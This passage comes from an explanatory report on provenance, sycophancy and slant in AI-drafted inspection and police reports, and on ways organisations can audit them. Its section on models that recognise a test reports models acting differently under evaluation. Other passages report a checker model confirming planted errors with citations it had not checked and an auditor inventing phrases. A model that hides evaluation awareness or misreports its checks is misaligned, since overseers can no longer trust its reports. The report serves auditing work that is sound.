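The original version of *SB 524* would have required the drafting program to keep every change and identify who made it, but Assembly amendments narrowed this audit trail (California Legislature, 2025). Anyone with the first draft and the final report can still work out most of the edits, but not who made them or in what order. The enacted text does not require agencies to keep the officer's request or the model's version number, so an agency could comply fully and still be unable to test whether the officer's view had influenced the draft.

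The law also seems not to cover an officer who types notes into an ordinary chatbot, as the housing inspector did. Its definition of AI applies to systems that draft narratives from camera recordings or enhance an officer's dictated report.

Utah's law is broader but requires less. *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (Utah Legislature, 2025), in effect since 7 May 2025, covers any police report or other law enforcement record written partly or wholly with generative AI. The record must contain a disclaimer, and its author must certify that they have reviewed it for accuracy, but nobody has to keep a draft. *Navigating the Artificial Intelligence Governance Landscape* (Felix, Kanewske and Elliott, 2026) compares California's law with broader AI acts in Texas, Colorado and Utah. Of those four, only California's is specifically about report writing.

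Prosecutors have set their own rules. EFF reports that the prosecuting attorney's office in King County, Washington, refuses police narratives written with AI. *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (Grigg, 2026) reported in November 2026 that prosecutors in Maricopa County, Arizona, had emailed police agencies about disclosing AI use in their reports.

Both state laws rely heavily on a signature. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* describes experiments at Carnegie Mellon University in which experienced officers corrected prewritten reports with planted errors. They missed many, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. The experiments took place outside normal police work, and the officers had no training in editing AI text, so trained officers might do better. A signature shows who accepted responsibility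 for a report, but it is only weak evidence that the person found its mistakes.

The European Union's AI Act sets two labelling duties for text. Suppliers of AI systems must mark AI-generated text in a machine-readable form, except where the system only helps with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter the user's input. Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. The Act set both duties to start on 2 August 2026, but in 2025 the European Commission proposed giving suppliers more time to comply with the marking duty for systems already on the market.

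The disclosure duty does not cover an internal inspection report, because nobody publishes it. A published board summary would usually fall under the exception for human review. The marking duty does not depend on publication, so it could cover the inspector's draft. But the mark would show only that a machine had produced the text, not anything about her remark or the gutter.

### Hard cases

Suppose a clerk on the repairs desk reads an AI summary of a flat's file and types "tenant causing damp" into a work order. The clerk has seen neither the flat nor the inspector's notes. The software records the clerk as the author, and a rule that labels AI-generated text would leave the sentence unlabelled. PROV can represent the clerk's entry as an activity that used the summary, but only if someone records that use. A log might show that the clerk opened the summary, but that wouldn't prove the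 sentence came from it.

Readers can just as easily make the opposite mistake. If the inspector examined the wall, dictated her findings and had an assistant correct the grammar, the report would carry an AI label even though it was based on direct observation. For anyone weighing the two reports as evidence, whether the writer saw the wall matters more than whether a machine chose the words.

Copying can also separate text from the record of its origin. Draft One's users often paste its text into another company's records system without the logs. Departments can have the tool insert a notice at the top or bottom of each draft, but officers can delete it before copying. If they do, Axon's audit trail would still record that the tool had produced a draft, but a reader of the pasted text would see no sign of it. If the housing authority kept its first drafts, it could search them for the same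 words and find the source of an exact copy, though a paraphrase would be much harder to match.

The report on the flat remains the hardest case even with a complete history. If the authority has kept all seven items, an auditor can read the notes, see the remark about condensation, and confirm that the inspector changed nothing in the draft and that the team leader never opened the photographs. This is far more than most organisations could find out today. It gives the auditor good reason to suspect the report, but someone still has to inspect the wall to find out whether the gutter caused the mould.

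The slant may also have begun before any document existed. An inspector who expects condensation may photograph the clothes horse and never look up at the roof. Her notes would be authentic and would pass any system's check for completeness, but they would still be one-sided. Thorough documentation might even protect her report from scrutiny, if a reader takes a long list of sources and signatures as proof that someone checked the findings.

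With a derivation record linking its documents, Ms J's landlord could have checked whether its staff had used the contractor's earlier findings or started afresh. A reviewer who saw two unconnected reports with different conclusions would have had a reason to ask why, but could not have told from the record which report was right.

### Recalling a batch of reports

Provenance is most useful once someone has found an error by other means. A food company that learns of a contaminated ingredient uses batch numbers to find the affected jars, even if it doesn't know which of them would make anyone ill. The authority could do the same if its supplier announced that a version of the assistant had been too agreeable for three working days. It files 2,000 reports a year, or about eight each working day, so the version field would narrow the search to about 24 reports. Inspectors could then return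 to those flats, and the authority could follow the links from any corrected entries to the board summary and the ranking model.

Provenance links are harder to maintain once a record leaves the organisation. *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* (Ferguson, 2025) describes how police reports influence charges, pretrial detention, plea bargains and sentences. Insurers and crime statisticians also use these reports, so a police department that corrected one would need to notify people whose files it doesn't control. By the time they were notified, a defendant might already have accepted a plea bargain.

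Provenance data cannot identify which records a shared assumption has affected. If the housing authority's inspectors have blamed tenants for years, the affected reports will have many dates, authors and model versions, and nothing in their histories will distinguish them from the sound ones. The authority would have to look for the slant in the reports themselves.

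## How to detect a slant in the record

The damp report would pass a fact check because every statement in it matches the inspector's notes. To find the slant, the housing authority has to compare the report with something other than those notes, such as a draft written without the inspector's remark or the year's other reports.

### Why checking facts is not enough

*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) measured how little of a summary's slant a fact check would detect. Each of the 160 scenarios gave a model six true facts to summarise about a decision someone faced, three in favour and three against. Twelve model set-ups summarised each set of facts twice, once under neutral instructions and once on behalf of an institution that wanted a particular outcome, such as more customers for a financial product. The instructions never asked a model to mislead anyone.

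The neutral summaries included 99.6% of the unfavourable facts, and those written with the institution's goal included 98.5%. A reviewer who checked only for missing facts would have passed nearly all of the summaries. But the goal clearly moved favourable facts nearer the beginning in 11 of the 12 set-ups, and it made the wording more favourable in all 12. In the paper's illustration, a maximum cost of $8,900 becomes "just $8,900". This isn't sycophancy in the narrow sense, because the slant came from the institution's goal and not from the user's belief. The effect was strongest in media, workplace and financial scenarios and close to zero in legal ones.

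One of the measures in *JANUS* is easy to apply to an inspection report. It is the difference between the number of words on each side of the question, divided by the total. A draft with 60 words on washing and ventilation and 12 on the gutter and the wall scores (60 − 12)/72, or 0.67. An even split scores zero. A high score doesn't prove a slant, because the evidence may favour one side, so Giannouris and colleagues subtract the score of the neutral summary. The housing authority would need a neutral draft to do the same.

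### Paired drafts

An auditor can test for a slant by giving the assistant the notes from a past inspection and requesting the report in three ways. One request includes the inspector's remark that the problem is condensation, one includes the opposite remark, that it is a building fault, and one includes no opinion. The requests are otherwise identical, as in Allen and Peterson's hospital experiment. The assistant writes many drafts for each request, and raters score them all without knowing which request produced which draft.

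Suppose the raters score what each draft would lead them to believe, from 0 (certainly the building) to 10 (certainly living habits), and an independent surveyor scores the notes on the same scale.

| What the raters or surveyor read | Average score |
|---|---|
| Drafts after the remark about condensation | 7 |
| Drafts with no opinion in the request | 6 |
| Drafts after the remark about a building fault | 3 |
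| The notes themselves (surveyor) | 4 |

In these invented results, the inspector's opinion can move a report by four points. An auditor who left out the reversed version would have seen a difference of only one point and might have concluded that the assistant hardly reacts to its users. The drafts with no opinion from the inspector also score two points above the surveyor, so that slant comes from the model or the authority's standing instructions.

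If the scores for each version have a standard deviation of 1.5, about 35 drafts per version give an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference. The auditor should spread the drafts over many flats, because 35 drafts about one flat show little about the others. Doubtful cases are the most useful to test, because a remark is most likely to change the answer there.

Human raters are worth their cost here. Batzner and colleagues found that none of the sycophancy studies they reviewed had measured how people perceive the behaviour. But raters from the same office may find a report full of ventilation advice normal, so some should come from elsewhere, such as a roofing firm.

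Paired drafts test the assistant, not the finished record. An inspector may correct the slant before she signs, and the authority can check whether she did if it has stored her first draft. The method also can't detect a slant in the notes, because all three versions are based on them.

### Published tests of sycophancy

An organisation choosing an assistant may prefer to look up how models score on an existing test. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) describes one that costs about a dollar per model. It asks about 20 personal decisions, such as what to call a cat or which job to take, and accepts only "yes" or "no". The user asks neutrally, with a confident "right?" or with a tentative "maybe?". Each question runs once for each option, so a model's own preference for one option cancels out.

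The first version of the study, in July 2026, covered 45 models and one wording of the question. The October version covers 106 models and three wordings. The table shows how often the models agreed, in per cent.

| Wording of the neutral question | Neutral | "..., right?" | "..., maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is Luna the better choice?" | 48 | 41 | 68 |
| The same question, with both names mentioned first | 31 | 29 | 59 |
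| "Should I go with Luna?" | 71 | 54 | 75 |

In the last row, "right?" lowers agreement by 17 points, so the models seem to resist a user who wants confirmation. When both names are mentioned, "right?" makes almost no difference. A sycophancy score that subtracts a neutral condition therefore depends on how the tester words that condition. The same applies to paired drafts.

The tentative version drew more agreement than the confident one in nearly every model. Adding "I've settled on Luna" before the neutral question raised agreement by 24 points on average, and raised it in 105 of the 106 models. A model could therefore do well on a test built around "right?" and still agree with an inspector who writes that she has settled on condensation. Parikh warns that a model trained against a test's fixed phrasing will look cured on that test. The questions have no correct answers, and nobody knows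 how well a model's yes or no about a cat's name predicts what it will emphasize in a report.

A neutral-looking question can also contain an assumption. When *FramingQA* (2026) keeps the facts fixed but changes which answer the question mentions, models answer inconsistently. An auditor should therefore vary the wording of requests such as "describe how the tenant's habits caused the damp", as well as any stated opinions.

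*THESIS-MoE* (Hassani, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) uses matched questions with and without a stated belief. It calculates how strongly the model prefers the answer that agrees with the user, then subtracts the model's preference for the same answer when the user states no belief. Zero means the belief made no difference, and a negative result means the model moved away from it. Negative results are useful to know about because an assistant that reacts against its users also distorts the record. The calculation needs the model's internal scores for each answer, which many commercial suppliers don't provide.

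*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tests longer conversations with 500 scenarios in which a simulated user sends five messages and may repeat a request or press a point. A model judge scores sycophancy separately from empathy, so an assistant doesn't lose marks for acknowledging that someone is upset. A reply fails if it opens by praising a draft and buries a serious objection among minor edits, which is close to what happened to the gutter. The developers built each scenario twice and preferred the version that made a trial model fail, so failure rates on the test will be higher than in ordinary use.

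### The direction of errors

Records already in the database need a different approach. Suppose an audit of the housing authority's reports finds 40 errors, 31 of which favour what the author believed. Under a sign test, if each error were equally likely to go either way, the probability of 31 or more favouring the author's belief would be about 0.0003, or 0.0007 if the auditor was equally interested in a slant the other way.

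That is strong evidence against a 50:50 split, but we shouldn't expect random mistakes to split evenly. In the earlier example with 2,000 reports, 120 of the 200 random mistakes wrongly blamed tenants. If every inspector expected condensation, those 120 mistakes, or 60%, would favour the author. The chance that 31 or more out of 40 random mistakes would favour the author is then 1.6%.

People also slant reports without an assistant, as in the case of Ms J. The better baseline is therefore the errors in reports that comparable inspectors wrote by themselves in the same period. If 26 out of 40 such errors (65%) favoured the author, reports with the same slant would produce 31 or more out of 40 about 6% of the time. Even this figure overstates the evidence against the assistant, because the 65% is an estimate from a small sample. The authority would need about 200 errors from each kind of report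 to reliably detect a difference between 65% and 77.5%.

The result also depends on what the auditor counts as an error. An auditor who counts only false statements will miss the gutter in the last line, so omissions, misplaced emphasis and unwarranted certainty have to count too. Identifying these takes judgment, and an auditor who knows the author's opinion may see signs of it that aren't there. One person should therefore look for errors without knowing the author's view, and another, using a record of that view such as the saved request, should then mark whether each error favors it. Several errors by the same author are not independent evidence, so the probabilities above hold only if each error comes from a different author or the analysis accounts for the grouping.

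### How many reports to check

If 2% of a large set of entries are slanted, a random sample of *n* entries has a 0.98^*n* chance of containing none of them. A 95% chance of including at least one slanted entry therefore requires a sample of at least 149 entries. The authority would have about 40 slanted reports a year, and a sample of 149 would contain three of them on average.

If the auditor recognises only half of the slanted entries, the sample has to grow to 299 entries for the same chance of finding one. To estimate a rate near 2% to within one percentage point either way, the authority would have to check about 750 entries, even with an auditor who recognised every slanted entry.

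The sample also has to be random. The reports tenants complain about will contain more errors than usual, and the ones a team leader chooses to reopen will depend on what he already suspects. If the slant is concentrated in one estate, the authority can learn more by drawing a separate random sample there.

### Two reviewers and planted errors

Even a careful audit misses some errors, and a second reviewer makes it possible to estimate how many. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 errors in a set of reports, another finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the errors the first reviewer found, so she probably finds about half of all errors, which would put the total at about 30. Together they found 25, so about five probably remain. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish live in a lake. With counts this small, the true total could plausibly lie anywhere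 from 25 to about 36.

The estimate assumes that the reviewers find errors independently and that each error is about equally easy to find. If both believe that tenants cause damp, they will both miss the errors that fit this belief. There could be 30 errors they would recognise and another 30 they wouldn't, and the calculation would still give 30. A heating engineer and a roofer might notice different kinds of error, which would reduce the overlap between their lists and make the estimate too high. They are still the better pair for detecting a slant that matches the office's opinion, because one of them might list the errors that fit it.

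Planted errors avoid this problem, because the auditor knows how many there are. The auditor alters copies of some reports, mixes them with other reports and counts how many of the errors reviewers catch. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) used a careful version of this method to test AI systems. They planted 357 errors, ranging from subtle to blatant, in copies of 30 recent scientific papers, with no more than four errors in each copy. Each system also reviewed an unaltered copy of every paper, which would expose a system that objected to everything.

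An unaltered document may contain real faults, so someone has to check each unexpected finding before counting it as a false alarm. The test in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), which used 150 planted errors, counted any real fault that a reviewer found as a false alarm. It could also credit a reviewer for pointing to the right place without identifying the error.

The housing authority would have to plant slanted reports to measure how well reviewers detect slant. It could take a balanced report and move the mention of the gutter to the end, delete the word "possible", or expand the ventilation advice to three paragraphs. A reviewer who catches every false humidity reading might miss all of these changes. The altered copies must stay out of the live database so that they don't corrupt the real records.

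### Watching for changes in the totals

The authority can also track how often its inspectors choose each value in the "cause of damp" field, which takes little work and covers every report. With about 167 reports a month and a usual share of 40% for condensation, chance alone will move the monthly share by up to about seven points either way. A rise to 45% would therefore be hard to tell from chance in one month but would stand out over a quarter. A fault in the assistant that lasted only a few days would affect too few reports to show up in the totals.

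A rise in "condensation" entries can also be real. If fuel prices go up before a cold winter, people heat their homes less and more walls get wet from condensation. An authority that introduced its assistant that October couldn't tell from the rise alone whether the weather or the software caused it. To find out, it could give the assistant to some teams a few months before others and compare their reports from the same season. It could also check records the assistant doesn't write, such as gutter repairs and repeat complaints. If "condensation" entries rise and tenants still report damp after following the advice, the entries are probably wrong.

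Totals show only changes, so a slant that predates the monitoring will appear as a steady line. They also miss sycophancy where inspectors' opinions are evenly split, so the authority should compare the entries of inspectors who visit similar homes. Entries that drift apart suggest that the assistant is following its users, while convergence suggests that the model has its own slant.

Software could also count cautious words such as "possible" and "may", but the results would be hard to interpret. In Balani and Panda's experiment, reports on the sample that was too small contained an average of 6.8 such words after a neutral request. The average fell to 1.6 both when the user was eager for significance and when the user asked for strict honesty, yet the eager requests led to far more wrong conclusions. A drop in cautious words may mean that the reports have become overconfident or just that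 they are more direct.

### Using a model as the checker

Few organisations have enough staff to reread thousands of reports, so many will consider giving the job to another model. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes an early trial in which the team put 39 deliberate errors into a table of details from ten documents about health and urban planning. When asked to compare the table carefully with the documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found two of the errors.

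The model explicitly approved most of the rest. It confirmed nine of ten wrong publication dates and all seven wrong descriptions of a policy's objective. It didn't detect when the researchers swapped whole rows or columns, and it cited page numbers for the misplaced entries as though it had looked them up. This feedback would have made a reviewer more confident in the table. The trial tested one model in autumn 2024, with simple instructions and five documents at a time, so it is a poor guide to what current models can do.

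The newer systems that Zubeldia and colleagues tested did much better, but results varied widely by model. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 found 61% of the planted errors in the astrophysics papers and 81% in the machine learning papers. With a one-sentence request, GPT-5.5 found 60% of the astrophysics errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%. Most systems raised false alarms in fewer than 10% of checks on unaltered papers.

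The errors most like a slant were those that misreported a cited source. In astrophysics, the single models found between 4% and 22% of these. The researchers' own system, Skepthical, which always fetches and reads the cited papers, found 47%. It did not have this lead in machine learning, where the models' training seemed to cover the literature already. An inspector's notes would not be in any model's training data, so the astrophysics result is probably the better guide for the housing authority. A checker that sees only the finished report cannot tell that the gutter was prominent in the notes.

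How the organisation sets up the task also affects the result. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two older models found 12.1% of the errors in manuscripts when given an ordinary request and 22.2% when told to verify the content. With the ordinary request, neither model found any of the errors that reversed a trend. In *ProReviewer* (2026), the best system found 27% of single errors planted in 115 papers. It had noted some of the errors it missed in its working log but left them out of the final review, so an auditor should keep the log.

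Checking documents in large batches is especially risky. Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026), in *When Auditors Fabricate*, asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find absurd phrases they had planted in documents. It found 50% of them when it checked one document at a time. In large batches it found 2.8% and also reported phrases that were in none of the documents, such as "telepathic squirrel". Software can catch invented phrases by searching for each one in the original text, but a text search can't verify a complaint about emphasis.

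A model can also replace the human raters who compare paired drafts. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that the order of two answers barely affects the newest models' judgments, but length, emotional tone and signs of authority still do. This is a problem when the slant itself consists of added length and signs of authority, as with the extra paragraphs on ventilation and the phrase "the inspector has identified". *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for twelve such biases, including sycophancy, and found bias widespread even among strong judges.

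The wording of a question can also change a model judge's verdict. According to Balani and Panda, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 model judges about the same content in positive and negative forms, in effect "is this fair?" and "is this unfair?". Some judges gave inconsistent answers up to 66% of the time. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two prompts with the same meaning led to different majority verdicts on several of ten questions. An auditor should ask each question in both forms and discard verdicts that contradict each other.

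Even a filename can influence the score. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) had three current models rate the writing in four of his own documents, 152 times for each of six filenames, such as "Document_from_Chen" and "Document_from_Claude". The average effects were only about 0.1 to 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, but they varied by document. When the filename suggested that Claude rather than a rival model had written the text, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored one document 0.75 points higher and another 0.56 points lower. These effects largely cancel in an average, so a judge that seems unbiased overall can still be unreliable on individual reports. An auditor who names a file "condensation_view" also reveals to the judge which version it is reading.

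Model judges are more dependable for comparisons than for absolute levels. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) measured how loaded terms and premises change the political stance of models' answers, and scored the answers with three judges. Each of the 60 effects had the same direction with all three judges. But one measure of how often models reversed their stance was about 8% with two of the judges and 20.5% with the third. The housing authority could reasonably trust a model judge's finding that drafts are more one-sided after the inspector's remark, provided the drafts are anonymous and people have checked a sample. It should not rely on one model's figure to tell its board what percentage of its reports are slanted.

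### Models that recognise a test

Anyone who tests an assistant assumes that it behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Developers now report problems with this assumption in their system cards, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model shows significant rates of awareness that it is being evaluated. The model doesn't always mention this awareness in its written reasoning, so an auditor can't rule it out by reading that reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings, and that readers should take its awareness of evaluations into account.

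Neither statement concerns sycophancy in inspection reports, and a model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave better in it. But published tests are easy to recognise. Parikh notes that a recent model could take a demand for a "yes" or "no" on a matter of taste as a sign that it is being evaluated, and answer accordingly. Paired drafts can look much more like ordinary work if the auditor uses real notes and sends the requests on a normal working day through the usual software, with the usual standing instructions. The inspector's remark should keep her abbreviations and spelling mistakes.

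## What organisations can do, and how well it works

The inspector could have kept her assumption out of the draft by leaving one sentence out of the chat. Even if she includes it, the housing authority can still act when she reads the draft, when her team leader reviews it, or when someone reuses the entry. Nearly all the evidence on these remedies comes from experiments on chat replies, diagnoses or group discussions, so applying it to filed reports requires some inference.

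### Changing the request

*Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) compared how language models reply to questions and to statements with the same content, such as "Is al dente pasta preferable to soft pasta?" and "Al dente pasta is preferable to soft pasta". The study tested three models and used two of them to rate all the replies for sycophancy. Replies to questions scored close to zero, and replies to statements scored about a quarter of the scale higher. Scores rose further when users said they believed the statement, and further still when they said they were convinced of it.

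The researchers then tried several remedies on the statements. The numbers in the table come from their statistical model and are useful only for comparison. Lower numbers mean less sycophancy.

| What happened to the user's statement | Estimated sycophancy |
|---|---|
| The model simply answered it | 1.13 |
| The model had instructions not to be sycophantic | 0.51 |
| The model turned it into a question, then answered | 0.16 |
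| A second model turned it into a question and passed on only the question | −0.55 |

The authority could build the last method into its drafting software. Whatever the inspector typed, the assistant would receive her notes and the question "What do these notes suggest about the cause of the damp?" The wording needs care, because a question like "Did the tenant's habits cause the damp?" still suggests an answer. The experiment covered hobbies, relationships and health, and nobody has tested the method on reports.

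Softening an opinion is not enough. Parikh tested "I've settled on Luna", which made models agree more, and the softer "I'm leaning toward Luna". Of 17 models that resisted the confident "right?", 15 agreed with the softer wording at least as often as they did when the user expressed no preference. The inspector has to leave her opinion out of the request but keep what she saw, such as "The wall is wet only where the washing hangs", even though it favours her view.

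She should probably leave out her job title too. On medical questions, *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) found that the odds of a sycophantic answer were 2.62 times as high for users who said they were physicians as for laypeople. Seo and colleagues found that claims of expertise had little effect, so this may be limited to medicine. Sycophancy also varied far more between questions than between models. An organisation might therefore gain more from finding out which of its reports are vulnerable than from changing supplier.

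### Instructions to the assistant

Telling an assistant not to flatter is the easiest remedy, but the results are mixed. In *SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026), telling nine open models to judge social situations independently of the user's perspective tended to reduce sycophancy. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) found that an instruction not to be sycophantic helped some models and made at least one worse. The instruction helped least when users sounded certain, which is when the models were most sycophantic.

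Bhalla and Gligorić got better results from a procedure in which the model identifies what the user has suggested, works out what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, reasons without either suggestion, and then answers. Their score compares how often a model gives a certain answer when the user favours it and when the user opposes it. A score of 0 means the user's view makes no difference, and 1 means the answer is ten times as common when the user favours it. With users who sounded certain, the procedure cut Claude Opus 4.6's score from 1.40 to 0.02. But it pushed Claude Haiku 4.5, which already tended to contradict users, to −0.37, so an answer became more than twice as likely when the user opposed it as when the user favoured it. The models were answering yes-or-no debate questions, and each request needed ten worked examples.

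Reminding the model after it has written a draft may work better than giving it a longer instruction at the start. In Okumura's experiment, a one-sentence reminder restored the model's caution about causal claims even though it came after the model had given its advice, so software could send a similar reminder automatically after each draft.

*Trusting the Tool* reports code-checking experiments in which the best instruction looked promising at first but failed on new material. A separate step checked each claim against the code and showed the model the claims that failed. This raised accuracy by 12 percentage points when the notes contained false assurances. For a second model, the gain was half as large and could have been due to chance. In the housing example, a similar step would check the sentence "no further investigation is necessary" against the notes before anyone reads the draft.

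These steps probably work only if the model has room to write before it answers. According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), whether a model gives in to a challenge or corrects itself depends on how much it can write before answering. Software that requires a value for "cause of damp" before an explanation may lose the benefit.

### The cost of a stubborn assistant

Telling an AI assistant to be critical in general can distort a report as badly as flattery, as happened with Balani and Panda's harsh requests. Instructions aimed only at the user's opinion can cause a less obvious problem. When Shapira and colleagues told models to resist the user's suggestions, the models also became less willing to accept the same suggestions from experts, textbooks and tools, which the instructions had not mentioned. The two effects had a correlation of 0.87 in four leading models.

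Training can have the same effect. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained four small open models to keep a correct answer when a user objected without evidence. On one fact-checking dataset, the training made one model give in 32.9 percentage points less often, but about 50 points less likely to correct a wrong answer when shown real evidence. On another dataset, the same training improved both behaviours. Training for both behaviours at once still failed to improve both in seven of 16 combinations of model and dataset.

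*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports an earlier experiment in which models trained on examples of resisting users accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of users' correct suggestions. Models trained with a method that rewarded better reasoning accepted 64.8% to 79.6%, so the trade-off between resisting users and accepting their correct suggestions varies with the training method.

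A stubborn assistant would keep "condensation" in the authority's draft even after the roofer's report arrived. Tests of a new instruction should therefore include cases where the assistant ought to change its answer. An instruction about evidence, such as "mention every possible cause that the notes support, and say what would tell them apart", seems safer than one about attitude, though no experiment has tested that wording on inspection reports.

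### What developers have changed

By their own measurements, developers have reduced sycophancy. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships. The company built training scenarios from the ways people push back in such conversations. It then tested newer models by having them continue real conversations in which older ones had been sycophantic. On relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7's rate was half that of Opus 4.6, and it improved on other subjects too. Another Claude model graded the responses. Anthropic says it can't attribute the improvement to the new training data, because much else changed between the two models.

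Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that sycophancy "markedly improved" over the previous version, while discouraging or moralising replies became slightly more common. Yet the same model adopted the user's suggested answer 78% of the time in the experiment by Shapira and colleagues. These results are compatible because a model can stop praising people's plans and still give their factual claims too much weight. A supplier's figure for sycophancy in chats about relationships is therefore a poor guide to how its model will fill in a form, and an organisation needs to compare paired drafts of its own reports.

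### Committing to a finding first

The authority could ask the inspector to record her own finding before she sees a draft. This makes it harder for a fluent draft to replace her judgment, and it lets an auditor compare her finding with the final report.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this idea with 199 people who chose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. The researchers call these arrangements cognitive forcing. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions under them than when they were simply shown the suggestion and an explanation, but they still accepted some. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than those who don't.

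An experiment with professionals suggests that committing to a judgement before seeing an AI's advice can take little extra time. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional reading first took no longer. They also agreed with the AI less often, whether its advice was right or wrong, and found the AI less useful. When they disagreed with it, they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. So committing first seems to have made them more stubborn without making them better at telling good advice from bad, which is much the same trade-off as in the models.

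It also does little to correct an assumption the author already holds. The inspector would have recorded "condensation" before opening the chat, and might have become more attached to it. She needs to write down what she observed before she names a cause, preferably on a form that asks about the gutter, the roof and the outside wall as well as the washing.

Forensic laboratories have a similar problem. In 2006, Itiel Dror and colleagues gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had judged to match years earlier. They told the examiners that these were the prints the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid bombing case. Four of the five changed their conclusions, three of them to a definite mismatch. The sample was tiny, but the prints had not changed, so the story must have affected their conclusions. Some laboratories now have examiners describe the crime-scene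 mark before they see the suspect's print, and record any changes they make afterwards.

The same order would help the team leader. He could look at the photographs and the moisture reading, choose a cause, and only then open the report. If his choice differed from the inspector's, they could discuss the difference. *Trusting the Tool* cites research suggesting that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking them is easier than doing the task unaided. Three photographs beside the report might therefore help more than a link to a folder of 60.

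The yearly count needs a different kind of commitment, because an analyst can reword the instructions for sorting reports until the totals look right. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers publish their whole procedure and then run it on the first suitable model released afterwards. They tested 11 set-ups on 20 models, using two tasks with no real effect to find. When a set-up produced a false effect on one model, it failed to do so on the next about 73% of the time. The authority could at least fix its definition of each cause before anyone sees the year's totals, although that would not help if the definitions already favoured condensation.

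### Assigned and real dissenters

If everyone in the office already expects condensation, a better order of work may only produce the same opinion three times. Organisations often try to solve this by appointing a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the prevailing view. In a 1986 experiment with business students, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan found that groups with a devil's advocate made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus. However, the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and keener to work together again.

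An assigned devil's advocate seems to be less useful than a person who really disagrees. People can discount an objection when they know the speaker was assigned to make it. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) compared a sincere minority with three versions of the assigned role. The sincere minority led people to produce more and better solutions than any of the three did. In a related study from the same year, an assigned advocate tended to make people think of more arguments for what they already believed.

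The housing authority can consult real dissenters rather than invent them. The tenant in the damp flat may well disagree with the report, and the roofer would probably look at the gutter first. In Ms J's case, the specialist contractor had already disagreed with the landlord's staff. Sending the tenant the draft finding, with a few days to reply, would give it a reader who has different knowledge and a strong reason to read it closely. Some tenants will dispute correct findings, and officers will have to spend time responding.

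Organisations can also require documents to record doubts and alternative explanations. The American intelligence agencies adopted a common standard for analysis, Intelligence Community Directive 203, in 2007 and revised it in 2015. It requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, express their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and judgments, and consider alternatives. It also assigns probability ranges to words such as "likely", which means 55% to 80%. Under such a standard, the damp report might read: "There is a roughly even chance that condensation caused the mould. This rests on one visit and one moisture reading. Nobody has tested whether the gutter wets the wall." The directive also asks analysts to explain changes from earlier judgments. Under the same rule, Ms J's landlord would have had to explain why its staff no longer accepted the contractor's findings.

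There is little published evidence that the directive has made intelligence assessments more accurate. Marcoci and colleagues (2019) had 15 people use its criteria to rate 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. Individual raters agreed poorly even after training, but averages over several raters were reliable. They recommend at least three raters per report. Most housing teams couldn't have three people rate every file, but they could do it for a sample.

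A language model can act as the dissenter at almost no cost. Chiang and colleagues (2024) gave groups an AI's recommendation and added a second model as devil's advocate. They found some evidence that groups relied on the recommendation more appropriately when the advocate argued against it, and people usually did not report a much heavier workload. The findings of Nemeth and colleagues suggest that people may discount a model's objections because it has no sincere opinion. But the ordinary chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment seems to have helped by raising points people had missed, which does not require sincerity. A dissenting model is less likely to raise points that the drafting model missed, since models tend to make the same errors.

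### Repairing the record

When the roofer finds that the gutter caused the mould, someone has to record that in the database. The authority could add a question to the form that closes a repair job: "Did the work show a different cause from the one on file?" If the answer is yes, staff would correct the entry, keep the old value with the reason for the change, and follow the entry's links to the letter, the board summary and the next inspection. They would also need to search for copies without links, because an error that survives in one source can reappear in later documents, as it did in Liu's simulation of news articles.

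Without such a system, corrections can fail to reach the people who need them, as a case from science shows. Schneider and colleagues (2020) studied citations of a clinical trial report that a journal had retracted in 2008 for falsified data. Researchers were still citing the report 11 years later, and almost none of those who cited it after the retraction mentioned that it had been retracted.

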